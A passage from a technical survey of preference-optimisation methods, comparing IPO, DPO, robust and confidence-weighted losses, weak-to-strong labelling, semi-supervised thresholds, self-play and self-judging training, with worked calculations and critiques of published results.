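| 100% | 70% | 5.0 | 2.0 | infinite | 8.5 |

Random label flips multiply IPO's gap by 1 − 2ε in every row. They also multiply each win rate's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so IPO's optimum on the flipped labels is its optimum on clean labels with τ/(1 − 2ε) in place of τ. Flips at a rate of 30% therefore have the same effect as raising τ from 0.1 to 0.25. A developer who tunes τ on the quality of the policy's responses compensates for this without knowing ε. With DPO, flips shrink the gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones, multiplying it by 0.18 in the third row and 0.39 in the first, so no single change of τ can correct for them.

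These optima are averages over many labels. With one hard label per pair, IPO's target is still +5 or −5 nats, so the policy approaches the average only by generalising across similar pairs.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Two common remedies combine the loss on the recorded pair, L(y_w, y_l), with the loss on the same pair in the opposite order, L(y_l, y_w):

- Label smoothing minimises (1 − ε)L(y_w, y_l) + εL(y_l, y_w). Applied to the DPO loss, it goes by the name of conservative DPO.
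- Robust DPO minimises [(1 − ε)L(y_w, y_l) − εL(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan prove in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) that the robust loss, averaged over random label flips with probability ε, equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Averaging over the two possible records gives the loss in the correct order a weight of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1 and the loss in the wrong order a weight of [ε(1 − ε) − (1 − ε)ε]/(1 − 2ε) = 0.

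The argument works for any pairwise loss. With IPO's squared loss, both remedies reduce to a change of target. Smoothing multiplies 1/(2τ) by 1 − 2ε, and the robust correction divides it by 1 − 2ε. Again with τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the best gaps in nats for a consistently preferred pair are:

| Loss | After one correct label | Over many labels, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 5 | 2 |
| IPO with label smoothing | 2 | 0.8 |
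| IPO with robust correction | 12.5 | 5 |
| DPO | infinite | 8.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Robust DPO | infinite | infinite |

Smoothing keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which may help when labels are poor, but it does not correct flipped labels. For IPO, a sweep over τ covers both smoothing and correcting for flips when the flip rate is the same for all pairs.

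The correction restores the mean but increases the variance. Each label now sets a target of +12.5 or −12.5 nats, so the standard deviation of the target rises from 4.6 to 11.5 nats and the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 6.25. Estimating one pair's gap to within a standard error of 1 nat would take about 130 labels instead of 21. Dividing by 1 − 2ε scales the signal and the noise equally, so it adds no information about which response is better.

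The theoretical guarantee has the same factor. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the loss of reward by a term of order (1/(1 − 2ε))√(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labelled pairs. The bound assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features and that the data cover those features well. Keeping the bound constant takes 6.25 times as many labels at ε = 0.3 as at ε = 0, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

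Robust DPO has a practical weakness that the average conceals. For one recorded pair, the weight on the gradient is τ times

[(1 − ε)σ(−τh) + εσ(τh)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.3, this expression starts at 1.25 and never falls below 0.75, while DPO's equivalent falls from 0.5 to zero. The robust loss on a single pair has no lower bound, so a policy that can fit each label separately keeps widening the gap. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded scores to bound the variance, but long training on a small dataset may not keep the scores small.

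The exact likelihood of a flipped label leads to a third loss:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(τh) + εσ(−τh)].

This loss has the correct minimum, although Chowdhury and colleagues reject it as biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. The average loss is lowest when the bracket equals the probability of the recorded preference, ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which happens when σ(τh) equals p. The loss is also nearly flat for a pair where the policy strongly contradicts the label, so a wrong label has little influence once the policy has learned the opposite from other pairs.

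Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO withstood label noise better than DPO and label smoothing in experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless replies. They flipped the labels themselves, so the errors were the kind the method assumes. When ε is unknown, they tune it by cross-validation. But the ordinary DPO loss on flipped validation labels is lowest for a policy that reproduces the flips, so a few hundred carefully checked labels are a better guide.

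### Errors that follow a pattern

Two annotators can both be right 70% of the time but make different kinds of error. One may flip labels at random, while the other is always right on 70% of the prompts and always wrong on the other 30%, perhaps because the wrong answers there are longer and sound more knowledgeable. At τ = 0.1, IPO's optimal gap for the first annotator is 2 nats in the right direction on every pair. For the second, it is 5 nats in the right direction on most pairs and 5 nats in the wrong direction on the rest. An audit that measures only overall accuracy gives ε = 0.3 for both. Applying the robust correction to the second annotator's labels moves the wrong targets from −5 to −12.5 nats.

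No choice of loss function can, on its own, separate an annotator's bias from a real preference. IPO, DPO and their corrected forms use only the share of labels that favour each response. If 60% of labels favour the longer response, training leads to the same policy whether that share comes from a bias or from a real preference.

A language model with fixed settings usually gives the same label each time it compares the same pair, so repeating the comparison does not reveal its errors. The effect of these errors on training depends on whether the policy can learn their pattern. If they all favour longer answers, for example, the policy learns to write longer answers. Errors unrelated to any feature the policy picks up tend to cancel across similar pairs, as random errors would.

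An expert can relabel a random sample to find patterns in the weak annotator's errors. With 400 pairs, an estimated error rate of 30% has a standard error of 2.3 points. For the same error rate in a subgroup of 50 pairs, such as those where the shorter response is right, the standard error is 6.5 points, so it is worth sampling more pairs from subgroups where a bias seems likely. The new labels also need to be accurate. If an annotator is right 80% of the time and the labels used to check it are right 75% of the time, with independent errors, the two agree on only 65% of pairs. Using the 35% disagreement rate as ε would give an estimate nearly double the true error rate of 20%.

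### Votes and confidence

With several labels per pair, the vote count can set the target. Suppose v of n votes favour the chosen response. A simple estimate of the preference adds k imaginary votes to each side,

p̂ = (v + k)/(n + 2k),

and the vote-weighted IPO loss is (h − (2p̂ − 1)/(2τ))². This is the soft-label target from online IPO, with a vote share in place of a preference model's output. At τ = 0.1 and k = 1, a vote of three to none gives a target of 3 nats, two to one gives 1 nat, and a single vote gives 1.7. Thirty unanimous votes give 4.7, close to the full 5. DPO can use the same p̂, and its best gap for three unanimous votes is then 13.9 nats instead of infinity.

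Using several annotators' votes reduces the variance that the robust correction increases. With three independent annotators instead of one, each right 70% of the time, the target without imaginary votes still averages 2 nats, but its standard deviation falls from 4.6 to 2.6. Annotators who share a bias, or three copies of the same model, do not provide this benefit, because their agreement raises p̂ without making the label more likely to be right.

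A model can also report its confidence after judging a pair once. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model to score responses under the Bradley–Terry model and convert its preference probability p for the response it picks into a weight C = 2p − 1. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimisation, multiplies each pair's loss by C:

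- for IPO, C(h − 1/(2τ))²
- for DPO, −C log σ(τh).

(The paper prints the IPO version with a minus sign in front, and minimising that formula would push h away from its target.)

A confidence weight and a soft target give different results even when they come from the same probability. Suppose the annotator is 55% sure of one label and 95% sure of another, so that C is 0.1 and 0.9. At τ = 0.1, the soft targets are 0.5 and 4.5 nats. Confidence-weighted IPO keeps the target at 5 nats for both pairs and gives the first a ninth of the second's weight. The first update is the same under both losses, because each has a slope of −C/τ at h = 0. After that, the soft-target loss keeps the full h² term, which pulls the policy towards the reference, while weighting reduces this term to Ch² and so weakens the pull on uncertain pairs. With weighting, enough training will therefore take even a 55% preference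 to the full 5 nats if the pair has no close neighbours in the data.

Calibration has to be measured, for example by checking whether about 90% of labels with p near 0.9 are right. Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated because it runs from 0 to 1, but that range doesn't establish calibration. If the annotator is overconfident and systematically biased, some of its worst labels will get the largest weights.

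### How well small models label

According to Afzali and colleagues, Tao and Li showed in 2025 that a model as small as OPT-125M (125 million parameters) could label data for a stronger policy, and that its labels sometimes matched or surpassed human ones. Tao and Li train the small model with DPO on some human comparisons. For each new pair of responses, they label as preferred the one whose probability this training raised more. They then train the strong policy on these labels with DPO.

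Afzali and colleagues compared this method with their own, using OPT-125M and Qwen 2.5 0.5B as annotators. In the main experiments, they trained the annotator on 30% of each dataset and used it to label the other 70% for the strong policy. The datasets were Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (70,781 pairs after a length filter), summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. For UltraFeedback, the labels in the "human" condition came from GPT-4.

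The main metric is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the trained policy's response higher than the response of the fine-tuned model that preference training started from. GPT-4 provided a second evaluation. The table gives IPO's results as percentages, averaged over the three datasets.

| Policy and evaluator | Original labels | Tao and Li's annotator, unweighted | Confidence-weighted |
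|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, reward model | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reward model | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| OPT 13B, GPT-4 | 55.1 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, GPT-4 | 81.4 | 78.9 | 83.6 |

Confidence-weighted IPO ranked first on all six combinations of policy and dataset when evaluated by the reward model, and on five of six when evaluated by GPT-4. Chance would not easily produce such consistent results, although each figure comes from a single training run. All the losses used τ = 0.5, so the experiments do not compare IPO with DPO fairly. If the version of the TRL library used in the experiments averaged log-probabilities over tokens for IPO, the target was 1 nat per token, which is very weak regularisation.

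Part of the lead over the unweighted labels comes from a better annotator. The annotator trained to score responses agreed with human labels on 65% of pairs on average, compared with 55% for Tao and Li's. Size mattered much less, as increasing the scoring annotator from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised agreement only from 62.5% to 65.7%.

According to the abstract, 20% of the human annotations are enough to beat standard DPO with all of them. This claim is based on scores of 70.3% and 69.7%, from one run each on the dialogue data. Even on the full test set of 3,805 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 30% of the annotations on the same data, human labels score 2.0 points higher with OPT 1.3B, while weak labels score 2.5 points higher with Qwen 7B. The human-labelled baselines also vary within the paper. For OPT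 1.3B on the dialogue data, the baseline is 64.4% in one table and 71.5% in another, a difference larger than most of the reported gains. A safer reading is that labels from a small annotator came close to human ones on this metric.

Tao and Li's results raise doubts about the metric. On the combined dialogue data, their annotator agreed with people on only 52% to 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Yet Qwen 14B scored 81.4% when trained with DPO on the annotator's labels, compared with 78.8% on human labels. The annotator's labels carry almost no information about the human annotators' preferences, so the improvement must have another source. The annotator may have consistent preferences that the evaluating reward model shares. The baseline may also have been easier to beat, because each strong model first learned to imitate the responses that its own annotator had chosen.

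Some baseline responses were poor. In one published example, the fine-tuned model's entire summary of a Reddit post was "You are an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content." A policy can beat such a baseline by learning to stay on the subject, and labels from a very small annotator can be enough to train that. Comparing policies directly avoids the problem of different baselines. In a direct comparison, the reward model scored the confidence-weighted 7B policy's responses higher than those of the policy trained on human labels on more than half of the prompts in all four test sets.

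An experiment with filtering led Afzali and colleagues to confidence weighting. Training on the annotator's labels for only the 30% of pairs it was most confident about outperformed training on human labels for all the pairs, by an average of 4.4 points for OPT 1.3B and 6.4 for Qwen 7B. These runs differ in both the labels and the choice of pairs. A run with human labels on the same confident pairs would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one. If human labels did equally well on those pairs, the small model would be useful for finding clear-cut pairs rather than for labelling them, and a developer who already has human labels could keep them and use the model only to set the weights.

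Confidence weighting reduced but did not remove the effect of a biased annotator. Afzali and colleagues added deliberately reversed safety labels to the annotator's training data. As the share of these labels rose from 5% to 20%, the strong policy's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's method. An annotator trained mostly on harmlessness data also produced a less helpful policy, because labels that were accurate for harmlessness were systematically wrong for helpfulness.

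### Transferring a weak model's shift

Tao and Li's labels record which response the small model's training favoured, but not by how much. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the size and does without labels for the strong policy. It takes a weak model before and after alignment, with DPO or PPO for example, and uses the change in log-probability as a reward:

r(x, y) = τ log(π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)).

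This is DPO's formula for the reward, applied to the weak model. Substituting the reward into the RLHF objective for the strong policy gives

γ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = log(π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt,

where γ sets how closely the strong policy stays to its own reference. Training can approximate this equation with a squared loss on the difference between the two log-ratios. For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels and the strong policy's target becomes h = h_weak/γ. Like IPO, the method then has a finite target for each pair, but the target comes from the weak model instead of being 1/(2τ) everywhere. If alignment widened the weak model's gap between two responses by 2 nats, the strong policy's target is 4 nats at γ = 0.5 and 1 nat at γ = 2.

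The strong policy inherits whatever the weak model learned, including any bias toward longer responses, but not the random label errors that cancelled out during the weak model's training. A γ below 1 magnifies what the policy inherits, and a small γ also makes the results harder to interpret. If a model inherits its own shift at γ = 0.5, for example, its log-ratio gaps double, just as they would if τ were halved. To show that the weak model adds something, a developer should compare the result with a strong policy trained directly on the original labels, with its own sweep over τ.

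Afzali and colleagues measured 55% agreement for Tao and Li's annotator, which is also a reason for caution because that annotator relies on the same log-ratio. The figure may be too low, however. Their main text says they compared the small model's raw probabilities, but their appendix says they compared log-ratios. If they used raw probabilities, which favour short responses, agreement would be lower for reasons that do not affect the log-ratio.

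### When the demonstrations are unreliable too

A supervisor who struggles to compare answers will often struggle to write them too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied this case on school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD) and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe instructions. They fine-tuned a larger model on demonstrations written by a small one, then used a classifier built from the same small model to compare the larger model's responses. The pairs ranged from Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B to Mistral 7B supervising Llama 3 70B.

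The fine-tuned policies did better than their supervisors, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. But DPO on the weak comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes reduced accuracy. Ye and colleagues traced this to a conflict in how to set τ, the regularisation strength. The policy had learned its supervisor's mistakes and needed large changes to unlearn them. Weak regularisation allowed those changes and raised accuracy when the judge was perfect, but led to over-optimisation when the judge was weak. With the weak judge, only a large τ gave any improvement, because it kept the policy close to its flawed starting point.

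Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, starting with the most confident comparisons and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
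5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the updated dataset, and repeat.

Step 1 splits the data because a model tends to repeat mistakes from prompts it has trained on. Step 5 restarts from the pretrained model to allow large changes without carrying over errors from earlier rounds.

Ye and colleagues say that the data improve as long as the annotator is right more than half the time. The threshold depends on the quality of the new answers. Let a be the share of comparisons in which only the new answer is correct, b the share in which only the old one is, and q the annotator's accuracy on both kinds of comparison. Replacing every losing demonstration changes the share of correct ones by aq − b(1 − q), which is positive when q > b/(a + b). If a is twice b, an accuracy above one third is enough. As the dataset improves, the old demonstration is the correct one in more of these comparisons,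 so the annotator has to be more accurate. Replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the models worse on every task, so some supervision is still necessary.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
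| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

IPO's finite target hardly helped. Label smoothing, which makes the policy more conservative, performed best among the preference losses. Robust DPO, which assumes that labels are flipped at random and amplifies every label, performed worst. We would expect this order if the label errors were systematic, as Ye and colleagues believe, but the differences are small.

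In another experiment, crowdworkers had only one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. With GPT-4o as judge, Llama 3 70B improved more from two rounds of refinement than from DPO. DPO did help in this experiment, but its gains levelled off when regularisation was weak. The results resembled those from the runs with poor demonstrations and good comparisons, probably because people could still tell which of two everyday answers was better.

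### Why the two studies disagree

Afzali and colleagues found weak labels about as useful as human ones, while Ye and colleagues found that weak comparisons hardly improved a policy. The use of confidence does not explain the difference, because Ye and colleagues restricted DPO to the 15% of comparisons about which the weak judge was most confident. This raised first-round accuracy in the GSM8K setting from 32% to 36%. Both studies therefore support using confidence, but the gain in the second was small.

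The learning rate may explain a small part of this. Ye and colleagues trained LoRA matrices with DPO at a rate of 10^−6, a tenth of what Hugging Face suggests for this kind of training, so the policy may have changed less than it could have. But the same settings produced clear gains with a perfect judge.

How success is measured probably matters more. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a small judge that cannot solve the problem will tend to accept convincing mistakes. A reward model that compares chat responses with a poor baseline also rewards relevance and completeness, which a small annotator can recognise. On Ye and colleagues' instruction task, where the metric was closer to this kind of comparison, DPO still did worse than refinement, so the metric is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

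The starting policies also differed. In Afzali and colleagues' experiments, the weak model only chose between existing responses, so the strong policy never imitated its text, and even a wrong choice could be a reasonable answer. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, the small model's errors were in the demonstrations themselves. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tests the effect of poor demonstrations alone, on film-review sentiment, by adding poor responses to the fine-tuning data and leaving the preference data unchanged. At the same KL divergence from the reference, DPO earned less reward with the added responses than without them, until the divergence passed about 10 nats and the rewards became similar. Good comparisons can thus make up for a poor start if the policy moves far enough from the reference, but moving that far is risky when the comparisons are weak.

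The two studies also differed in where their pairs came from. Afzali and colleagues' annotator labelled a fixed dataset much like the one it had trained on, whereas Ye and colleagues' judge compared new samples from a changing policy. When Afzali and colleagues used their own annotator online, it did far worse than a dedicated reward model, even without accounting for a policy learning to exploit its judge.

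Neither study tested accurate demonstrations together with weak comparisons on problems with known answers. Ye and colleagues ran DPO on weak demonstrations with either weak or perfect comparisons, and on only correct demonstrations with perfect comparisons. Testing the missing combination, which is the closest to Afzali and colleagues' setting, would show how much of the failure comes from the demonstrations. For now, a developer whose supervisors also write flawed demonstrations has good reason to use weak comparisons to repair those first. Confidence-weighted IPO is a more reasonable first choice when the existing responses are sound and the weak annotator only has to choose between them.

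## Training with few labels or none

A developer with only a few hundred comparisons, or none, must get the missing preferences from somewhere else. One option is to extend the few labels to a larger set of unlabelled responses. Another is to treat existing human-written demonstrations as the preferred responses. With no outside signal, the developer has to use the model to judge its own responses.

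### A threshold learned from a few comparisons

Semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO), from Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, combines a small set of comparisons with a large set of single responses, such as an old fine-tuning dataset. It scores each response with SimPO's reward, r = τ log π(y | x) / |y|, and repeats these steps during training:

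1. Score the chosen and rejected responses in the labelled pairs.
2. Estimate how each group's scores are distributed, by placing a small bell curve on every score and averaging the curves.
3. Find the threshold δ that would misclassify the fewest responses.
4. Label each single response good if its score is above δ and bad otherwise.
5. Train on the pairs with the SimPO loss, and on the single responses with −log σ(r − δ) for good ones and −log σ(δ − r) for bad ones.

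The losses in step 5 are an interpretation based on how the paper treats labelled pairs. In the paper's printed formula, the classifier for single responses would have no gradient when the assumed share of good responses is the recommended 50%, because it would always output one half.

At first, all the weight is on the labelled pairs. It then shifts to the single responses until the pairs' weight equals their share of the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 single responses, that share is about 3%.

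Lee and colleagues prove that a good threshold exists under certain assumptions. The scores of chosen and rejected responses must be independent samples from sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the chosen responses must have the higher mean. If the means are far enough apart, then with probability at least 1 − α a single threshold lies above every rejected score and below every chosen one in the labelled set. With n pairs and the same spread s in both groups, the required distance is

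2s√(2 log(2n/α)).

For 611 pairs and α = 5%, this is nine times the spread, and for 6,113 pairs it is ten times. Real scores overlap far more than that. If both groups are normally distributed, the best threshold mislabels 16% of responses when the means are two standard deviations apart and 31% when they are one apart. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and the threshold in step 3 is a reasonable rule without that guarantee.

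Using one threshold for all prompts creates another difficulty because it compares responses to different prompts, whereas a labelled pair compares two responses to the same prompt. A list of capital cities has a high average log-probability per token, while a good poem has a low one, so the threshold may partly separate predictable text from unpredictable text.

The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 1% or 10% of the UltraFeedback comparisons. SPA repeatedly labels the model's own responses, and SSRM trains a reward model partly on its own labels.

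| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 3 8B, 1% | Llama 3 8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| SSRM | 14.9 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

With Mistral, SSPO did better with 611 comparisons than any other method did with 6,113. With Llama and 611 comparisons, it matched SSRM. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 to $30 per comparison, so 611 comparisons would cost roughly $6,000 to $18,000.

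These results don't show how much the threshold contributed. SSPO also trained on 20,786 responses from UltraChat, a public set of chat demonstrations, while DPO, SimPO and KTO did not. The starting models had already been trained on UltraChat, which makes the comparison fairer, but further imitation of good responses could still explain part of the gain. In one published example, the SSPO model's instructions for sewing on a button followed the format of an UltraChat guide that the threshold had marked as good. A useful control would be to mark every UltraChat response as good instead of applying the threshold.

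A small experiment with GPT-2 raises a similar doubt. The model had to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, and Lee and colleagues swapped half of the labels, so the labels contained no information about which word was right. SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy with 10 labelled pairs, but its accuracy fell to 65.6% with 50 and 56.3% with 100. The correct answers must have come from elsewhere, such as the starting model or the unpaired data, although Lee and colleagues interpret the result as robustness to noise.

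### Demonstrations as chosen responses

SPIN, a self-play fine-tuning method from 2024, needs demonstrations but no comparisons. For each prompt, it treats the demonstration as the chosen response and the policy's own response as the rejected one. It trains on these pairs with a loss like DPO's, using the previous round's policy as the reference, then generates new responses and repeats the process. These labels can be wrong because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model's response is as good as the demonstration or better on some prompts.

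Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, adapt IPO to this setting. Let π_t be the policy from the previous round and u(y) = log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)). With y as the demonstration and y′ as the policy's own response, the self-play IPO loss is

(u(y) − u(y′) − 1/(2τ))².

If the policy reproduces the demonstration word for word, y and y′ are identical, so u(y) − u(y′) is zero for every policy and the loss is always 1/(4τ²). The pair then provides no gradient, and IPO's usual pull towards the reference disappears as well. In training on this pair alone, the response's probability could double or halve without changing the loss. The same happens with any loss that depends only on the gap between the two responses, including those of SPIN and SimPO. Wang and colleagues blame this for SPIN's instability over repeated rounds.

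This argument applies to identical responses, but a policy can match the demonstrators' distribution without producing the same response each time. Suppose the demonstrators and the policy both give answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Pairs of identical answers have no effect. About half of the pairs contain two different answers, and A is the demonstration in half of those, so the labels cancel out. The average self-play IPO loss is therefore lowest when the policy does not change.

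Overshooting is another possible cause of instability. Suppose the demonstrators choose A 60% of the time and the policy chooses it 50% of the time. Among pairs with different answers, A is the demonstration in 60%, so the best gap is 0.2/(2τ), or 1 nat at τ = 0.1. Training to that gap raises the policy's share of A to 73%, past the demonstrators' 60%. In the next round's pairs, B is the demonstration more often, so training lowers the share to 39%. The following round raises it to 83%. At τ = 0.25, the policy reaches almost exactly 60% in one round.

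Once the policy is close to the demonstrators' distribution, each round trained to its optimum multiplies the remaining error in the policy's log-probabilities by about 1 − 1/(4τ), so the rounds converge only if τ is above 0.125. With SPIN's logistic loss, the factor is 1 − 1/τ, so τ must be above 0.5. At τ = 0.1, SPIN's optimum in the example would go from 50% to 98% in the first round. Real runs stop before the optimum, so they overshoot less, but a τ that suits ordinary preference data may still be too low for self-play.

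Li and colleagues view SPIN as adversarial imitation, in which a reward function learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's text and the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. They show that SPIN's implicit reward has no upper limit and propose a squared penalty that bounds it. Self-play IPO has a similar bound. If demonstrators write a response 1,000 times as often as the policy does, SPIN's optimal log-ratio at τ = 0.1 is 69 nats higher for that response than for one that both write equally often. Under self-play IPO, the difference is at most 5 nats.

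The SPACE loss treats the two responses separately. With one generated response per demonstration, it is

−log σ(u(y)) − log σ(−u(y′)).

If both responses are the same text, this loss is lowest at u = 0, so the policy keeps that response's current probability. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest average loss matches the demonstrators' distribution, whatever the previous policy was. The loss also has no τ to set.

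They trained Mistral 7B on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations for five rounds with each method. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks, in per cent. The starting model scored 48.4.

| Round | Self-play IPO | SPIN | Self-play SimPO | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 48.1 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 52.0 |
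| 5 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 52.4 |

Wang and colleagues describe all three gap-based methods as declining after a peak, but self-play IPO stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model throughout. Self-play SimPO's final score depends on a jump of nearly ten points on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, where every other run in the comparison scored 29% to 32%.

SPIN is the clearest case of a gain that reversed. Its accuracy on GSM8K started at 37.7% and then went to 38.3%, 32.9%, 40.3%, 34.9% and 34.7%. Overshooting could cause such swings, but one benchmark is weak evidence for it. SPIN also made the demonstrations less likely while widening the gap between them and the model's own responses, which is the likelihood displacement seen in offline DPO. Under SPACE, the demonstrations became more likely, and GSM8K accuracy rose to 46.0%.

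When Wang and colleagues trained SPACE for more epochs on the first round's responses, the improvement levelled off below what a second round with new responses achieved. SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000, so generating rejected responses made each human demonstration more useful.

### The model as its own judge

Without demonstrations or comparisons, a model can still sample several responses and choose between them. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the self-rewarding language models that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024. One model writes responses and then, given a grading prompt, scores them out of five. The best and worst responses form a pair for DPO, and the process repeats with the updated model. Garg and colleagues object that this trains the model to write responses but not to judge them. One successor, meta-rewarding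 language models, also trains the model's judging. Another, self-evolved reward learning, filters the model's outputs and uses them to improve a reward model.

Whole-number scores produce many ties. Garg and colleagues propose a finer score, which they call implicit preference optimisation. Despite the shared acronym, it is unrelated to identity preference optimisation, and it trains with the DPO loss. The model reads a prompt and a response and answers whether the response is acceptable. The score is

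P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

taken from the probabilities of the first output token. In one of their examples, a correct Fibonacci function scored 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35. For training, the model writes four responses per prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones form the pair.

On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, eight instruction-tuned models ranked 60% to 78% of pairs correctly with this score, but only 17% to 50% with scores out of five. Guessing would get 50%, so the low figures probably count ties as errors. They show that the coarse scale often gives both responses the same score, not that the models usually prefer the worse one.

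The wording of the prompt also matters. Garg and colleagues used different prompts for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When they gave Qwen 2.5 7B prompts meant for other categories, average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%, and accuracy on mathematics from 56% to 21%. They chose the prompts by performance, which presumably required some labelled pairs, so the method may not be entirely free of human labels.

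The next table shows the average score on five benchmarks after one round of DPO on 4,000 prompts, in per cent.

| Source of the labels | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.8 | 7.8 |
| The model's scores out of five | 48.0 | 5.9 |
| The model's probability of "Yes" | 54.4 | 13.2 |
| A separate reward model | 53.1 | 14.9 |

(The paper prints 53.5 for the starting Mistral model, but that average leaves out one of the five benchmarks. Including it makes the gain from "Yes" probabilities 3.5 points instead of 0.9.)

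Scores out of five made both models worse. Mistral's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 40% to 29%. Labels from the reward model also lowered Mistral's IFEval score, to 32%, while the "Yes" probabilities left it at 39%. Most of Mistral's gain came from AlpacaEval, where another model judges the responses. Llama's largest gain was on a multiple-choice science test, from 22% to 46%. Most questions on that test have four options, so the starting score was no better than guessing. Part of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. Each result comes from a single run with at most 500 questions per benchmark.

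*Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2024) puts self-labelling into an online loop. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model judges them, so the judge can't drift during training. To reduce the number of comparisons, the judge first compares each response with an empty one and ranks them. Training then pairs the highest-ranked response with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. The DPO loss uses the judge's probabilities of answering "A" or "B" as soft labels.

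Some models are too weak to judge responses. The choices of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, matched people's on 45% of dialogue pairs and 52% of summary pairs. Fine-tuning it as a judge on 2% of the human labels raised these figures to 57% and 62%. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 67% on summaries without this training. Using 2,000 pairs, drawn from 200 prompts with 21 responses each, it improved its own summaries enough that GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's in 95% of comparisons.

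Part of that 95% may be due to length. Zhai and colleagues report that the judge favoured longer responses and that the policies' responses grew longer, and GPT-4 may also favour longer responses. In their dialogue experiments, a TinyLlama judge trained on 2% of the human labels matched human preferences on 57% of pairs, and the policy trained with it scored 0.955. A judge trained on all the labels matched them on 70% of pairs, but its policy scored only slightly higher, at 0.958. Evidently, even a poor judge could improve the metric. In the same setting, online DPO with hard labels was ineffective, the IPO loss did better, and DPO with soft labels did best.

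### What a model can learn from its own labels

A model's label depends only on the prompt, the responses and the model itself, so it adds no new information about what people want. Self-labelling can still improve a policy because a model may recognise a good response more reliably than it writes one.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability a. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it picks the correct one with probability q. If it writes two independent answers and keeps the one it prefers, the probability of a correct answer changes by

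a(1 − a)(2q − 1).

With a = 30% and q = 80%, accuracy rises from 30% to 42.6%. It stays at 30% if q is one half and falls if q is lower. If a is zero, accuracy stays at zero, because choosing between two wrong answers can't produce a right one.

Training on these choices moves the policy further in the same direction, so the result depends on how the judge's errors are distributed across questions. Suppose q is 80% because the model always judges correctly on four fifths of the questions and always wrongly on the rest. At τ = 0.1, IPO's best policy then has much higher overall accuracy, about 79%, but its accuracy on the questions that the model misjudges falls from 30% to about 0.3%.

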